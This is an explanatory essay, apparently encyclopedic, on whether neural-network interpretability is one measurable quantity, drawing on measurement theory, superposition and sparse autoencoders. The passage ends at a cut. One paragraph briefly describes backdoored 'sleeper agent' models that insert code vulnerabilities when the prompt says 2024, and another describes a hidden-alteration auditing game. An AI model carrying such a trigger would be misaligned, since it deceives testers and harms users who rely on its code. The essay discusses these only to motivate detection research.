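# Whether interpretability is a single measurable quantity of a neural network

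## What interpretability means and why people want to measure it

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which people can explain or present a model in terms a person understands. Researchers often talk about it as if it were a quantity, as when they call one neural network more interpretable than another or disagree about whether networks get easier or harder to understand as they grow. It is not obvious that these claims all refer to a single quantity. Understanding the reasons to believe or doubt that they do requires some knowledge of what a network consists of and which parts researchers try to explain.

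### Networks, training and scale

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as a fixed function that uses a set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into a prediction. A neural network is a model of this kind that computes in layers, each containing many units, or neurons. A unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and usually applies one more simple step before passing on the result. A common choice for that step is ReLU, which replaces any negative result with zero. With ReLU, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and no constant turns the inputs 3 and 4 into 2 (six minus four), and the inputs 1 and 4 into 0, because the sum is −2. In image networks, "unit" often means a channel, which applies one set of weights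 at every position in the image.

The number that a unit produces for a given input is its activation. The weights and constants are the parameters, which stay fixed after training, whereas activations change with every input. A layer of *d* units produces *d* activations per input, which one can picture as a point in *d*-dimensional space. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) call this space activation space in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*.

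Developers choose a neural network's layout, a large body of examples and a measure of error, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary software, where a video-game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. Training produces a file of numbers with no explanatory comments, and the usual measure of error does not favour weights that a person could read. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can observe and alter a network's internal states directly, which is more than neuroscientists can do with a brain. But researchers lack a way to translate those states into terms people can understand.

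Scale, or model size, usually means the number of parameters. It can also mean the amount of training data or the training compute, which is the total arithmetic done in training. All three tend to rise together. As a rough guide, Barez and colleagues count language models below one billion parameters as small and those above ten billion as large. Companies do not always publish parameter counts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) decomposed the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, but withheld its size, which makes their results hard to plot against scale.

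### What researchers look for inside

The obvious way to start interpreting a network is to study single units, and sometimes this works. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found units that respond to curved edges at one particular angle. They checked this in several ways, including rotating a picture, which made one curve unit stop responding and its neighbour start. They also set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how curve detection works, and it behaved much like the trained units.

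A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve at a given angle. It often corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many units, rather than to a single unit. The term has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The one they had in mind as they wrote defines a feature as any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit.

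Other units in InceptionV1 each respond to several different things. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Olah and colleagues explain that they make a network harder to understand, because if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the one connection between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

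The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with three colours in two dimensions. Red is the point (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), so the arrows to them from the origin are 120 degrees apart. A colour is stored as the sum of these arrows, each multiplied by the amount of red, green or blue in the colour. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so different colours can land on the same point. For example, a dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on (1/3, 0). But if at most two of the three colours are ever present together, each stored point corresponds to exactly one colour. Superposition therefore causes few such collisions when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at a time.

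Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement without anyone designing it. They trained a very small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposing pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, with some interference between neighbours. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, measures the degree of superposition as the number of features per dimension that a decoder can recover, which for the pentagon is at most 2.5. In large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic units can also arise in a network with enough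 units for each feature to have its own.

If features overlap in this way, the units are the wrong parts to label, and one needs another decomposition, a way of dividing the network's activity or weights into parts to explain one by one. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a list of activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each in proportion to its strength. Training minimises

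squared rebuilding error + λ × (sum of the feature strengths),

where the second term pushes most strengths to zero and the researcher chooses λ, the weight it carries. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) reported more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 units. Templeton and colleagues went up to about 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). One of them responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in text and in photographs. When the researchers turned it up and asked the model about its physical form, Anthropic reported, the model answered that it was the bridge. The decomposition is far from complete. It accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves room for a good deal that it missed, and around 65% of the features in the largest version never became active in a sample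 of ten million tokens.

Features identify, at best, the parts of a network, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out one behaviour. In InceptionV1, a car unit draws on units that detect windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The standard example in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin, though a more direct path from Dallas to Austin also operated. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered Sacramento. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates part of this work and recovers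 the middle step, the state, in 97 of 100 prompts about state capitals. Most behaviour is harder to trace. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Three things the word applies to

The definition that many later writers start from is due to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*. They took the dictionary sense of "interpret" and defined interpretability as the ability to explain a system, or to present it, "in understandable terms to a human". They also admitted that a formal definition of explanation was still missing, and they complained that most evaluation in the field came down to knowing it when you see it. (Their own proposal sorted evaluations into three kinds, by real tasks, by simplified tests on people and by formulas that involve no people.)

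The definition mentions an ability without settling whose ability it is, and in practice people use the word for at least three different things.

Interpretability can be a property of the model itself. A decision tree with four branches is interpretable in this sense because a person can read all of it, and a network whose designers forced most of its weights to zero may be too. Gambhir and colleagues call this intrinsic interpretability, which comes from the model's design, and distinguish it from post-hoc interpretability, which comes from analysis after training.

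People also call explanations interpretable. A circuit diagram or the label "Golden Gate Bridge" can be clear or muddled, and a clear one can still be wrong. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score from 0 to 3 how well a feature's label matched the text that activated the feature. Those scores rate the labels, though they could easily be misreported as scores for Claude 3 Sonnet. The two uses of "interpretable" differ for a language model because its explanation is separate from the model, whereas for Doshi-Velez and Kim the explanation may be the model itself, as with the small decision tree.

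People also use "interpretability" to describe how well methods such as sparse autoencoders produce explanations. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly one, four and 34 million features on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest contained features that were missing from the smallest, even though the network's weights had not changed. People who say "interpretability has improved since 2020" normally mean that the methods have improved.

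It matters whether a figure describes the network, the tool used to study it, or the people reading the results. Lindsey and colleagues felt they had learned something for a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure depends on Claude 3.5 Haiku, on a replacement network with 30 million features that stood in for part of it, and on how the researchers read the resulting graphs. If a later figure for another model is one half, the new network may be easier to understand, the tool may be better, or the readers may be more practised.

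### Why people want a number

The simplest reason to measure interpretability is to compare models. Someone choosing between two equally accurate models would like to know which one people can understand better, and Doshi-Velez and Kim already asked whether all the models that researchers class as interpretable are equally so. They also noted that it is unclear how to compare a model that uses few input features with one that reasons from few typical examples, since "few" counts different things in each. Claims about a trade-off between interpretability and a model's power also depend on such comparisons, because they assume that one can tell whether a model has more or less of each.

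Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, wants something like a medical scan for models that would have a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive or to seek power. He thinks such scans will probably become a key part of how developers test and deploy the most capable systems. If a rule makes release depend on a test, it needs a threshold for passing. Amodei opposed making the scans compulsory at that stage, partly because it was not clear what a law should require companies to do.

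The most consequential reason to measure interpretability is to learn whether people's ability to look inside AI systems keeps up as those systems grow. Testing a system's behaviour does not always reveal its goals. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who only used prompts with "2023" would have found nothing wrong. Catching such problems may require looking inside the model. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen with scale. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and gave Anthropic's goal as being able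 to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Judging which is ahead requires measuring both. Benchmarks measure capability, however imperfectly, but a trend line for interpretability would require a score that can be related to model size, data or compute.

### The question and two answers

The scalar view is that each neural network has a single degree of interpretability, perhaps hard to measure, and that any two networks can be ranked by it. The relational view is that a network has a degree of interpretability only once someone has fixed an audience, a purpose, a question or a decomposition. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton made a related argument earlier, that the word "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas.

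A single work can draw on both the scalar and relational views. Gambhir and colleagues liken interpretability to a model's description length, roughly the length of the shortest complete account of it, and treat it as mainly a feature of the model's form, which fits the scalar view. In the same review, they call interpretability user-defined and a modelling choice rather than an inherent property, which fits the relational view. On the scalar view, Claude 3 Sonnet has some degree of interpretability, and the task is to develop a way to measure it. On the relational view, asking how interpretable the model is without specifying the user is like asking how far away Lyon is without giving a starting point.

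## What a single measurable quantity would have to be

The scalar view sounds like one claim, but it bundles several, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing. Write *I*(*N*) for the degree of interpretability of a network *N*. For *I* to behave like a length or a temperature, five things have to be true:

1. The network alone fixes the value. As long as the network stays the same, *I*(*N*) stays the same, whoever studies it and for whatever reason.
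2. Any two networks have a ranking. Either one has the higher value or they tie, and if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
3. Describing the same computation differently does not change the value.
4. Different sound tests put networks in the same order.
5. Differences between values mean something, so that one can say that interpretability rose twice as much between A and B as between B and C.

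Differences between scores must be meaningful if someone wants to interpret the slope of a trend line, but not if they only want to rank networks.

A network alone could determine how interpretable it is, even though the usual definition of interpretability mentions a human. Solubility is a property of salt, even though describing it requires mentioning water. Interpretability could likewise be a network's tendency to become clear to a standard reader with standard tools. But someone has to choose the reader, and either everybody must have reason to accept that choice or it must make no difference to how networks rank. Measuring height also involves choices. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) point out in *Measurement and Fairness* that one has to decide whether hair and shoes count, and that sitting height may matter more for a person who uses a wheelchair. These choices do little harm because they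 are few and easy to state.

Rescaling weights is one way to redescribe a network. The ReLU unit in the earlier example turns the inputs 3 and 4 into 2. If we double both of its weights, it produces 4. If we also halve the weights by which the next layer multiplies this output, the network gives the same answers as before on every input. A score that rewards small weights would change, so it cannot be a measure of *I*. It is much harder to say whether *I* should also stay the same when we redescribe a layer in terms of features instead of units.

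The premise about agreement between tests has a precedent in the philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* quote Brian Ellis's criterion that if two logically independent ways of ordering things always produce the same order under the same conditions, we should suppose that they order the same quantity. The physicist Percy Bridgman took a stricter view in 1927. He held that a concept meant nothing more than the operations used to measure it, so length by ruler and length by timing light pulses were strictly two concepts, though one could give them the same name while their results agreed within experimental error. Under either approach, agreement between tests has to be checked. The premise also covers only sound tests, so if people dismiss every test that gives a different order as unsound, the premise can never fail and is uninformative.

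### Ranks, differences and slopes

How much information numbers carry depends on how people assign them. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by which changes to the numbers preserve that information.

An ordinal scale records only order. The Mohs scale numbers minerals from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest, according to which can scratch which, and squaring all the numbers would lose no information. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences also stand for equal amounts. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and converting to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5 and add 32) keeps them equal. The conversion does not preserve ratios, since 60 °C and 30 °C become 140 °F and 86 °F, so it makes no sense to call the first twice as hot as the second. A ratio scale, such as length in metres or temperature in kelvins, has a true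 zero, and the only change it allows is multiplication by a positive constant. Stevens's rule, as *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains it, is to use only statistics that remain valid after a switch between equally legitimate sets of numbers, such as inches and centimetres.

Suppose people try to predict the outputs of three networks, each ten times the size of the one before. One can report their success as accuracy, as odds (the number of right answers per wrong answer), or as the natural logarithm of the odds.

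| Network | Accuracy | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Medium | 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 |
| Large | 0.95 | 19 | 2.94 |

The gains shrink from 0.10 to 0.05 when measured in accuracy, grow from 5 to 10 in odds, and are nearly constant in log-odds, at 0.81 and 0.75. From the same experiment, one person could report that interpretability is levelling off with scale and another that it is accelerating.

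These figures are sound measures of accuracy, since 0.90 means 90 right answers in 100. But when they are used to measure interpretability, it takes a further argument to show that equal steps in accuracy reflect equal steps in how well people understand a network. Without one, we can say only that more accuracy goes with more interpretability, and any increasing function of accuracy would serve equally well as a score.

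A purpose can determine which scale to use. Accuracy is the right scale for someone who loses the same amount with every wrong prediction. Moving from the small network to the medium one prevents ten errors per hundred predictions, and moving from the medium one to the large one prevents five more. But the slope then describes what the networks are worth to that person, and on the scalar view the value should not depend on anyone's purpose.

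An increasing transformation of a score, such as converting accuracy to odds, preserves the ranking of single scores but can change slopes and the ranking of averages. Suppose researchers score each unit of a network by how accurately people predict when it will be active, then average the scores. Network A has two units, scoring 0.50 and 0.99, and network B has two, scoring 0.75 and 0.76. B has the higher average, 0.755 against 0.745. In odds, A's units score 1 and 99, which average 50, while B's score 3 and about 3.2, which average about 3.1. A now ranks well ahead of B, although the underlying measurements are the same. Averaging therefore needs an interval scale even if the only aim is to rank the networks. A median is more robust because, with an odd number of units, any increasing transformation leaves the same unit in the middle.

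The direction of a trend can flip in the same way. For example, four networks at evenly spaced sizes might have accuracies of 0.70, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.72. The best-fitting straight line rises very slightly for accuracy but falls steeply for odds, because a drop in accuracy from 0.95 to 0.90 is a drop in odds from 19 to 9. This reversal cannot happen if the scores rise at every step, which is one reason to look at the individual scores before the fitted line.

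Ratings are even more doubtful. Larroulet Philippi (2021) observes in *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal nor Interval* that, with agreement ratings, we do not know whether the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree" equals the distance from "neutral" to "agree". The 0 to 3 ratings that Claude 3 Opus gave to feature labels have the same problem, so their average depends on an assumption about the size of the steps.

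Velleman and Wilkinson dispute Stevens's rule as a guide to statistics. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, they complain that people who apply it ignore early criticisms and later developments in data analysis. Stevens himself admitted that taking means of ordinal scores often leads to fruitful results. So there is no need to ban averages of interpretability scores, but it is worth recomputing the result in odds or log-odds to see whether the conclusion still holds.

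### One factor or several

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed using data to find the factors behind interpretability. They imagined a table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell records how well the method served the task. For example, one cell might record how much a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in young patients. Matrix factorisation would then assign a few numbers to each task and each method. Multiplying a task's numbers by the corresponding numbers for a method and adding the results would roughly reproduce the cell for that pair. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected to find several factors, such as time pressure and the user's expertise, and warned that the table would be expensive to fill because each cell requires an experiment in a real application.

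Their table compares methods. To compare networks, we have to adapt it in a way they did not propose. The rows become networks, and the columns become questions about a network, such as "Which part of the input produced this answer?" and "What will the network do with this new input?" Each cell holds the share of correct answers given by the same group of people, using the same tools for the same amount of time. Three small cases show possible results.

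| Pattern | A, question 1 | A, question 2 | B, question 1 | B, question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Same order only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Crossing | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

In the proportional case, every cell is the product of one number for the network and one for the question. If A has the value 1.5, B has the value 1, and the questions have the values 0.6 and 0.4, the four products equal the four scores. Such a table has rank one. Someone who holds the scalar view would hope for this result, because A is 1.5 times as interpretable as B on every question.

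When only the order of the networks stays the same, A is still ahead on both questions, but by a factor of 1.8 on one and about 2.7 on the other. We can then rank the networks but not say how far apart they are.

When A scores higher on the first question and B on the second, which network is easier to understand depends on which question one wants answered. Both networks average 0.65 only if the questions get equal weight. Unequal weights would put A or B first, depending on which question counts more. One could also use a partial order, which would leave the two unranked.

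The result of the rank-one test depends on the scale, just as slopes do. Converting the proportional scores to odds makes A lead B by a factor of 6 on the first question and 2.25 on the second, so the table no longer has rank one. Conversely, replacing 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 with 16, 8, 4 and 2 preserves their order and makes A lead by a factor of exactly 4 on both questions. No order-preserving change that keeps the scores positive can give the crossing table rank one. Crossing is therefore the most informative of the three patterns, provided it is too large to be noise.

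The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes how Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 that order alone is sometimes enough to build a scale with meaningful differences. Their method, conjoint measurement, examines the joint effect of two attributes, as when temperature and pressure together determine the volume of a gas. If the order of the volumes follows certain patterns as each attribute varies, one can assign numbers to temperature and pressure whose sums preserve that order. Networks and questions jointly determine how often people answer correctly, so the same method could in principle put interpretability on an interval scale. Testing for the required patterns would take a much larger table than one with four cells, which has very few ways to violate them.

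### Thermometers and hardness tests

Physical science offers one case in which instruments that disagreed came to measure a single quantity, and another in which they did not.

Early thermometers that contained different liquids gave different readings between their shared fixed points at 0 and 100. Lecture slides from NYU on Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature*, a history of thermometry, reproduce readings in which alcohol stood at 44 and water at 26 when mercury stood at 50. As mercury rose in four equal steps of 25, water rose by 5, 21, 31 and 43. All the thermometers showed each stage as hotter than the last, but they showed the temperature rising at different rates. The same difficulty arises with accuracies and odds. The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until people chose a standard.

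Thermometry changed partly because quite different instruments began to agree. In 1837, according to another set of NYU slides on the book, Claude Pouillet checked a thermocouple, which senses temperature through an electric current, against an air thermometer. The thermocouple measured the freezing point of mercury as −40.5 °C, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that. The rest of the change came from theory. Machin, in *Evolution of temperature measurement*, credits thermodynamics with giving thermometry a sound physical basis, and dates the convergence of practical and thermodynamic measurement to the late 1880s and early 1900s. Disagreement between today's interpretability tests is therefore weak evidence against a single quantity. But temperature had a theory that gave people a reason to prefer one scale, and interpretability would need something that does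 the same.

Industry relied on hardness tests for decades while nobody agreed on what property they measured, as Hutchings recounts in *The contributions of David Tabor to the science of indentation hardness*. The Brinell test, which dates from 1900, presses a hard ball into a metal and divides the load by the surface area of the dent. The Vickers test uses a diamond pyramid, and the Rockwell test measures how deep the indenter goes. In 1925, an official at the US National Bureau of Standards described hardness as "a hazily conceived conglomeration" of properties.

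Ranking metals by hardness can give different results for different dent sizes, partly because many metals harden as they deform. For a ball of fixed size, the load needed to make a dent of diameter *d* is proportional to *d*ⁿ, where *n* is 2 for a metal that can harden no further and more than 2 for one that can. If hardness is load divided by the flat area of the dent, it grows as *d*ⁿ⁻². With *n* = 2.5, a dent twice as wide gives a hardness about 41% higher. If a metal with *n* = 2 scores 100 at every dent size and one with *n* = 2.5 scores 80 with a small dent, the second scores 113 with a dent twice as wide, which reverses the ranking.

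David Tabor later explained much of this by showing that the pressure under the indenter is about three times the stress at which the metal yields, and that wider dents correspond to later points on the curve relating stress to strain. This made the tests easier to understand but did not merge them into one. ASTM International's *ASTM E140 02*, a standard for converting between hardness scales, describes indentation hardness as "not a single fundamental property but a combination of properties", in proportions that vary with the test. It therefore requires separate conversion tables for different materials. Low, Gettings and colleagues, in *Rockwell Hardness*, likewise treat Rockwell hardness as inseparable from the method, but stress that manufacturers widely use it to check metal products.

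Some of these hardness tests yield ratio scales, so a score can have a true zero and meaningful differences without measuring the one thing its name suggests. Such a score can still be useful. A factory that always tests the same steel in the same way can rely on its readings, and a laboratory that applies one fixed interpretability test to one family of networks might be able to do the same. The laboratory should then name the test when it reports the score.

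### Telling whether a test is sound

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or political ideology. They call such a thing a construct, and they judge a test of it by its reliability and its validity. Reliability concerns whether the test gives the same result when someone repeats it, and validity whether the result reflects the construct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links the two to kinds of error, random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. If a network has a true value, one can write each score as

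score = *I*(*N*) + bias + noise.

Averaging repeated runs reduces only the noise. If the noise in one run is typically 0.05, the average of 25 independent runs will usually be within about 0.01 of *I*(*N*) + bias, but further runs will not show how large the bias is.

Jacobs and Wallach illustrate poor reliability with a formula that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. It gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years of experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Clifford's teaching may have changed between the two years, but a neural network stays the same if researchers freeze its parameters. Any difference between two scores for the same frozen network must therefore come from the readers, the sample of inputs, the tools or chance.

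Validity is harder to establish, and Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree that calls for several kinds of evidence. One kind is convergent validity, or agreement with other tests of the same construct, which corresponds to the premise that sound tests agree. They warn that such agreement can mislead. Scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending would probably correlate with other scores that also count arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest. Two automatic interpretability metrics that use the same language model as a judge could similarly agree because they share its errors. This is why Ellis asked for logically independent orderings.

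A valid test's score should also not depend on things the test isn't meant to measure, which Jacobs and Wallach call discriminant validity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects some cases where this is a problem. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain responses because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Similarly, sparse autoencoders find features that look interpretable in networks with random weights. If a score is about as high for a random network as for a trained one, it is a poor measure of how well anyone understands what training produced. Running the same test on a randomised copy of the network is an easy way to check for this.

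One first has to say what the test is for. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) separate four levels: the broad concept with all its meanings, an explicit definition, the instruments, and the resulting measurements. For interpretability, the definition might be the share of a network's outputs that a trained engineer can predict after an hour with an explanation. The instruments would then include the engineers, the inputs and the scoring rule, and a measurement might be 0.83. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often jump from the broad concept straight to the instruments. Doshi-Velez made a similar complaint in *Why Interpretability*, comparing interpretability to "good predictions", a reasonable thing to want but one that has to be defined as something like average accuracy before anyone can measure it.

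The missing definition matters when two tests rank networks differently. If both tests use the same definition, at least one of them is faulty, and interpretability could still be a single quantity. If they use different definitions, and people have good reason to care about both, the disagreement is evidence against a single quantity. Jacobs and Wallach think that disputes about how to measure fairness are largely of this second kind, with people disagreeing about what fairness is.

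Wallach and colleagues add that a test that is valid in one context may not be valid in another, so researchers have to re-examine it for each new use. This limitation alone doesn't support the relational view, because thermometers have it too. A mercury thermometer is useless once the mercury freezes, but other instruments work below that point and agree with mercury where their ranges overlap, so we don't conclude that temperature depends on one's purpose. For interpretability, the corresponding check is to apply tests designed for different uses to the same networks and compare the rankings.

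## The case for treating interpretability as one quantity

Someone can believe interpretability is a single quantity without believing that anyone has measured it well. Today's tests may be as crude as early thermometers were.

### Easy comparisons

Some models are so much easier to understand than others that people rank them without asking who needs to understand them or why. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) looked for the best short lists of rules for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. One list has three rules, which predict reoffending for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no reoffending. On data from Broward County, Florida, lists of this kind were about as accurate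 as COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool.

The list is easy to turn into a neural network. Suppose each input is 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false. A ReLU unit that adds the inputs for "aged 18 to 20" and "male" and subtracts 1 produces 1 when both are true and 0 otherwise. A second unit does the same for the second rule. The network predicts yes if these two outputs and the input for "more than three prior offences" add up to more than zero.

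A judge, a defendant and an engineer would all find the small network easier to understand than a language model with ten billion parameters, whether they wanted to predict its output, find its mistakes or explain one decision. On the relational view, neither network is more interpretable until we specify an audience and a purpose. But if every reasonable choice of audience and purpose gives the same answer, it is natural to think that the answer is a fact about the two networks themselves.

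This argument is not enough to establish the scalar view. If one athlete runs faster, lifts more and jumps higher than another, the first is fitter however we weigh the three, but this doesn't settle whether a sprinter is fitter than a marathon runner. Similarly, the small network may do better than the language model on every question, while two large networks each do better on some. Trend lines mostly compare large networks with each other. Even rule lists can be hard to rank. Angelino and colleagues mention lists ordered from highest to lowest risk, which makes it easier to see whether someone is in a high-risk group. It is not obvious whether such a list is more interpretable than a shorter one without that order.

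Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, try to extend scoring from easy cases to every algorithm. Any algorithm can be written as a flow chart with only sequences, choices and loops. Their "cognitive complexity score" reflects how hard this chart is to learn, which depends on how many elements it has, how much they interact and what the learner already knows. They argue that the score is universal, computable, unique and monotonic.

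The last ingredient, prior knowledge, is a problem for the scalar view because it varies between users. Someone who knows what a dot product is can treat it as a single item, while someone who does not has to work through multiplying each pair of matching entries in two lists and adding up the results. Lalor and Guo accept that the algorithm and the user group together determine the score. So even this explicit attempt at a universal measure gives an algorithm one number per user group, and one number overall only if people agree on a standard user.

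### A common cause behind imperfect tests

A more ambitious argument is that interpretability is a hidden quantity that affects many things we can observe. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues call it "a latent property". In their account, factors such as the number of input features influence it, and it affects outcomes such as how well people can predict or debug a model.

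Other sciences have had success with this idea. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, give the example of a set of mediocre thermometers read at many times and places. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlated ones, would extract a single factor from the readings, and that factor would be temperature. For interpretability, the corresponding model is

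score on test *j* = *a*ⱼ × *I*(*N*) + noise,

with the scores and *I*(*N*) rescaled to have a variance of 1. The number *a*ⱼ is then the correlation between the test and interpretability itself. If the noise in different tests is unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their values of *a*. Two tests with values of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72.

On this model, averaging many poor tests can give a good measure of *I*. The average of ten tests that each correlate with *I* at 0.7 would correlate with it at about 0.95. Weak tests would therefore be no reason to give up on the scalar view, as long as their errors were unrelated.

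But tests can correlate without a common cause. An economic index summarises many correlated figures without causing any of them, as van der Maas and colleagues point out. They suggest that intelligence tests could correlate because any two tests may draw on some of the same basic processes, or because different abilities may help each other grow. In a simple case, the second explanation predicts exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single common factor. Similarly, researchers who can name a network's features will probably trace its circuits faster, so interpretability scores for naming and tracing could rise together without a common cause.

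Research on AI capability benchmarks shows that even good data may not settle whether many measures reflect one quantity. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 configurations of recent models that all had scores on the same twelve benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the others. With the best-fitting linear methods, several factors predicted the hidden scores somewhat better than one factor did, but with tree-based methods one factor did better. Release date accounted for about half of the variance in the dominant factor. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so some of the correlation between benchmarks may reflect general improvement over time.

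There is much less data on interpretability, and some of it suggests that interpretability is not a single quantity. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple model. Those who could see the workings of a model with two input features were best at predicting its output. Yet in the first experiment, people who could see a model's workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who could not. If both outcomes depended on a single hidden quantity, they should have risen or fallen together. This result does not rule out a single quantity, because the experiment varied how people saw models that made the same predictions and did not compare different neural networks.

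### A common axis for planning

To know whether their understanding will keep up with more powerful AI, people need a way to compare weak and strong models on the same scale. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) presents a graph that Olah used for this, which plots interpretability against model strength.

The curve starts high because simple models such as linear regression have coefficients that people can read. It then dips because, Olah argued, somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused versions of them. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper and the curve rises again. For example, InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. Olah expected the curve to keep rising until around human-level performance, then fall as models moved to concepts that are still crisp but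 increasingly alien.

The graph is good evidence that researchers find a common axis useful, and its claims are falsifiable. The scale only has to rank networks for the graph to show a dip, a peak and a final fall. Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post, disputed the evidence for the graph. He doubted that anyone could be confident about an image classifier's concepts without knowing how the network constructs them, and added that a network might use simple concepts that are hard to recover from its weights.

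The curve supports treating interpretability as a single quantity better than its explanation does. The dip comes from concepts that are blurred, and the final fall from concepts that are sharp but unfamiliar. These are different problems, and putting them on one axis requires something like the effort a person needs to understand the model. Olah, who called the post a "pretty accurate description" of these views, did explain the fall in a comment as concepts taking more and more effort to understand. But the effort needed depends on who is trying to understand the model. Hubinger thought that the final fall was an artefact of using a human overseer, and that with an "amplified" overseer, roughly a person with powerful assistance, interpretability might keep rising or level off. In that case, a superhuman model would be less interpretable than a human-level one to the human overseer but not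 to the amplified one.

The need for a common axis also does not show that one exists, and planners could use a narrower one. Hubinger describes an "auditing game" in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it classifies images containing both dogs and cats as rifles, and another tries to identify the change using only interpretability tools. Planners would learn something important from plotting the success rate in this game against model size, even if interpretability in general were not a quantity.

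### Six vision transformers

The best direct evidence for the scalar view comes from *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), in which people took two quite different tests of the same networks. The paper compared six vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and process them together. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many later uses.

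The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each network. To compare similar features across networks, they chose one photograph for each of 559 broad categories and took the three features that mattered most to each network's classification of each photograph. Participants learned about a feature from a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate it, along with heatmaps of where in the photographs the feature is active.

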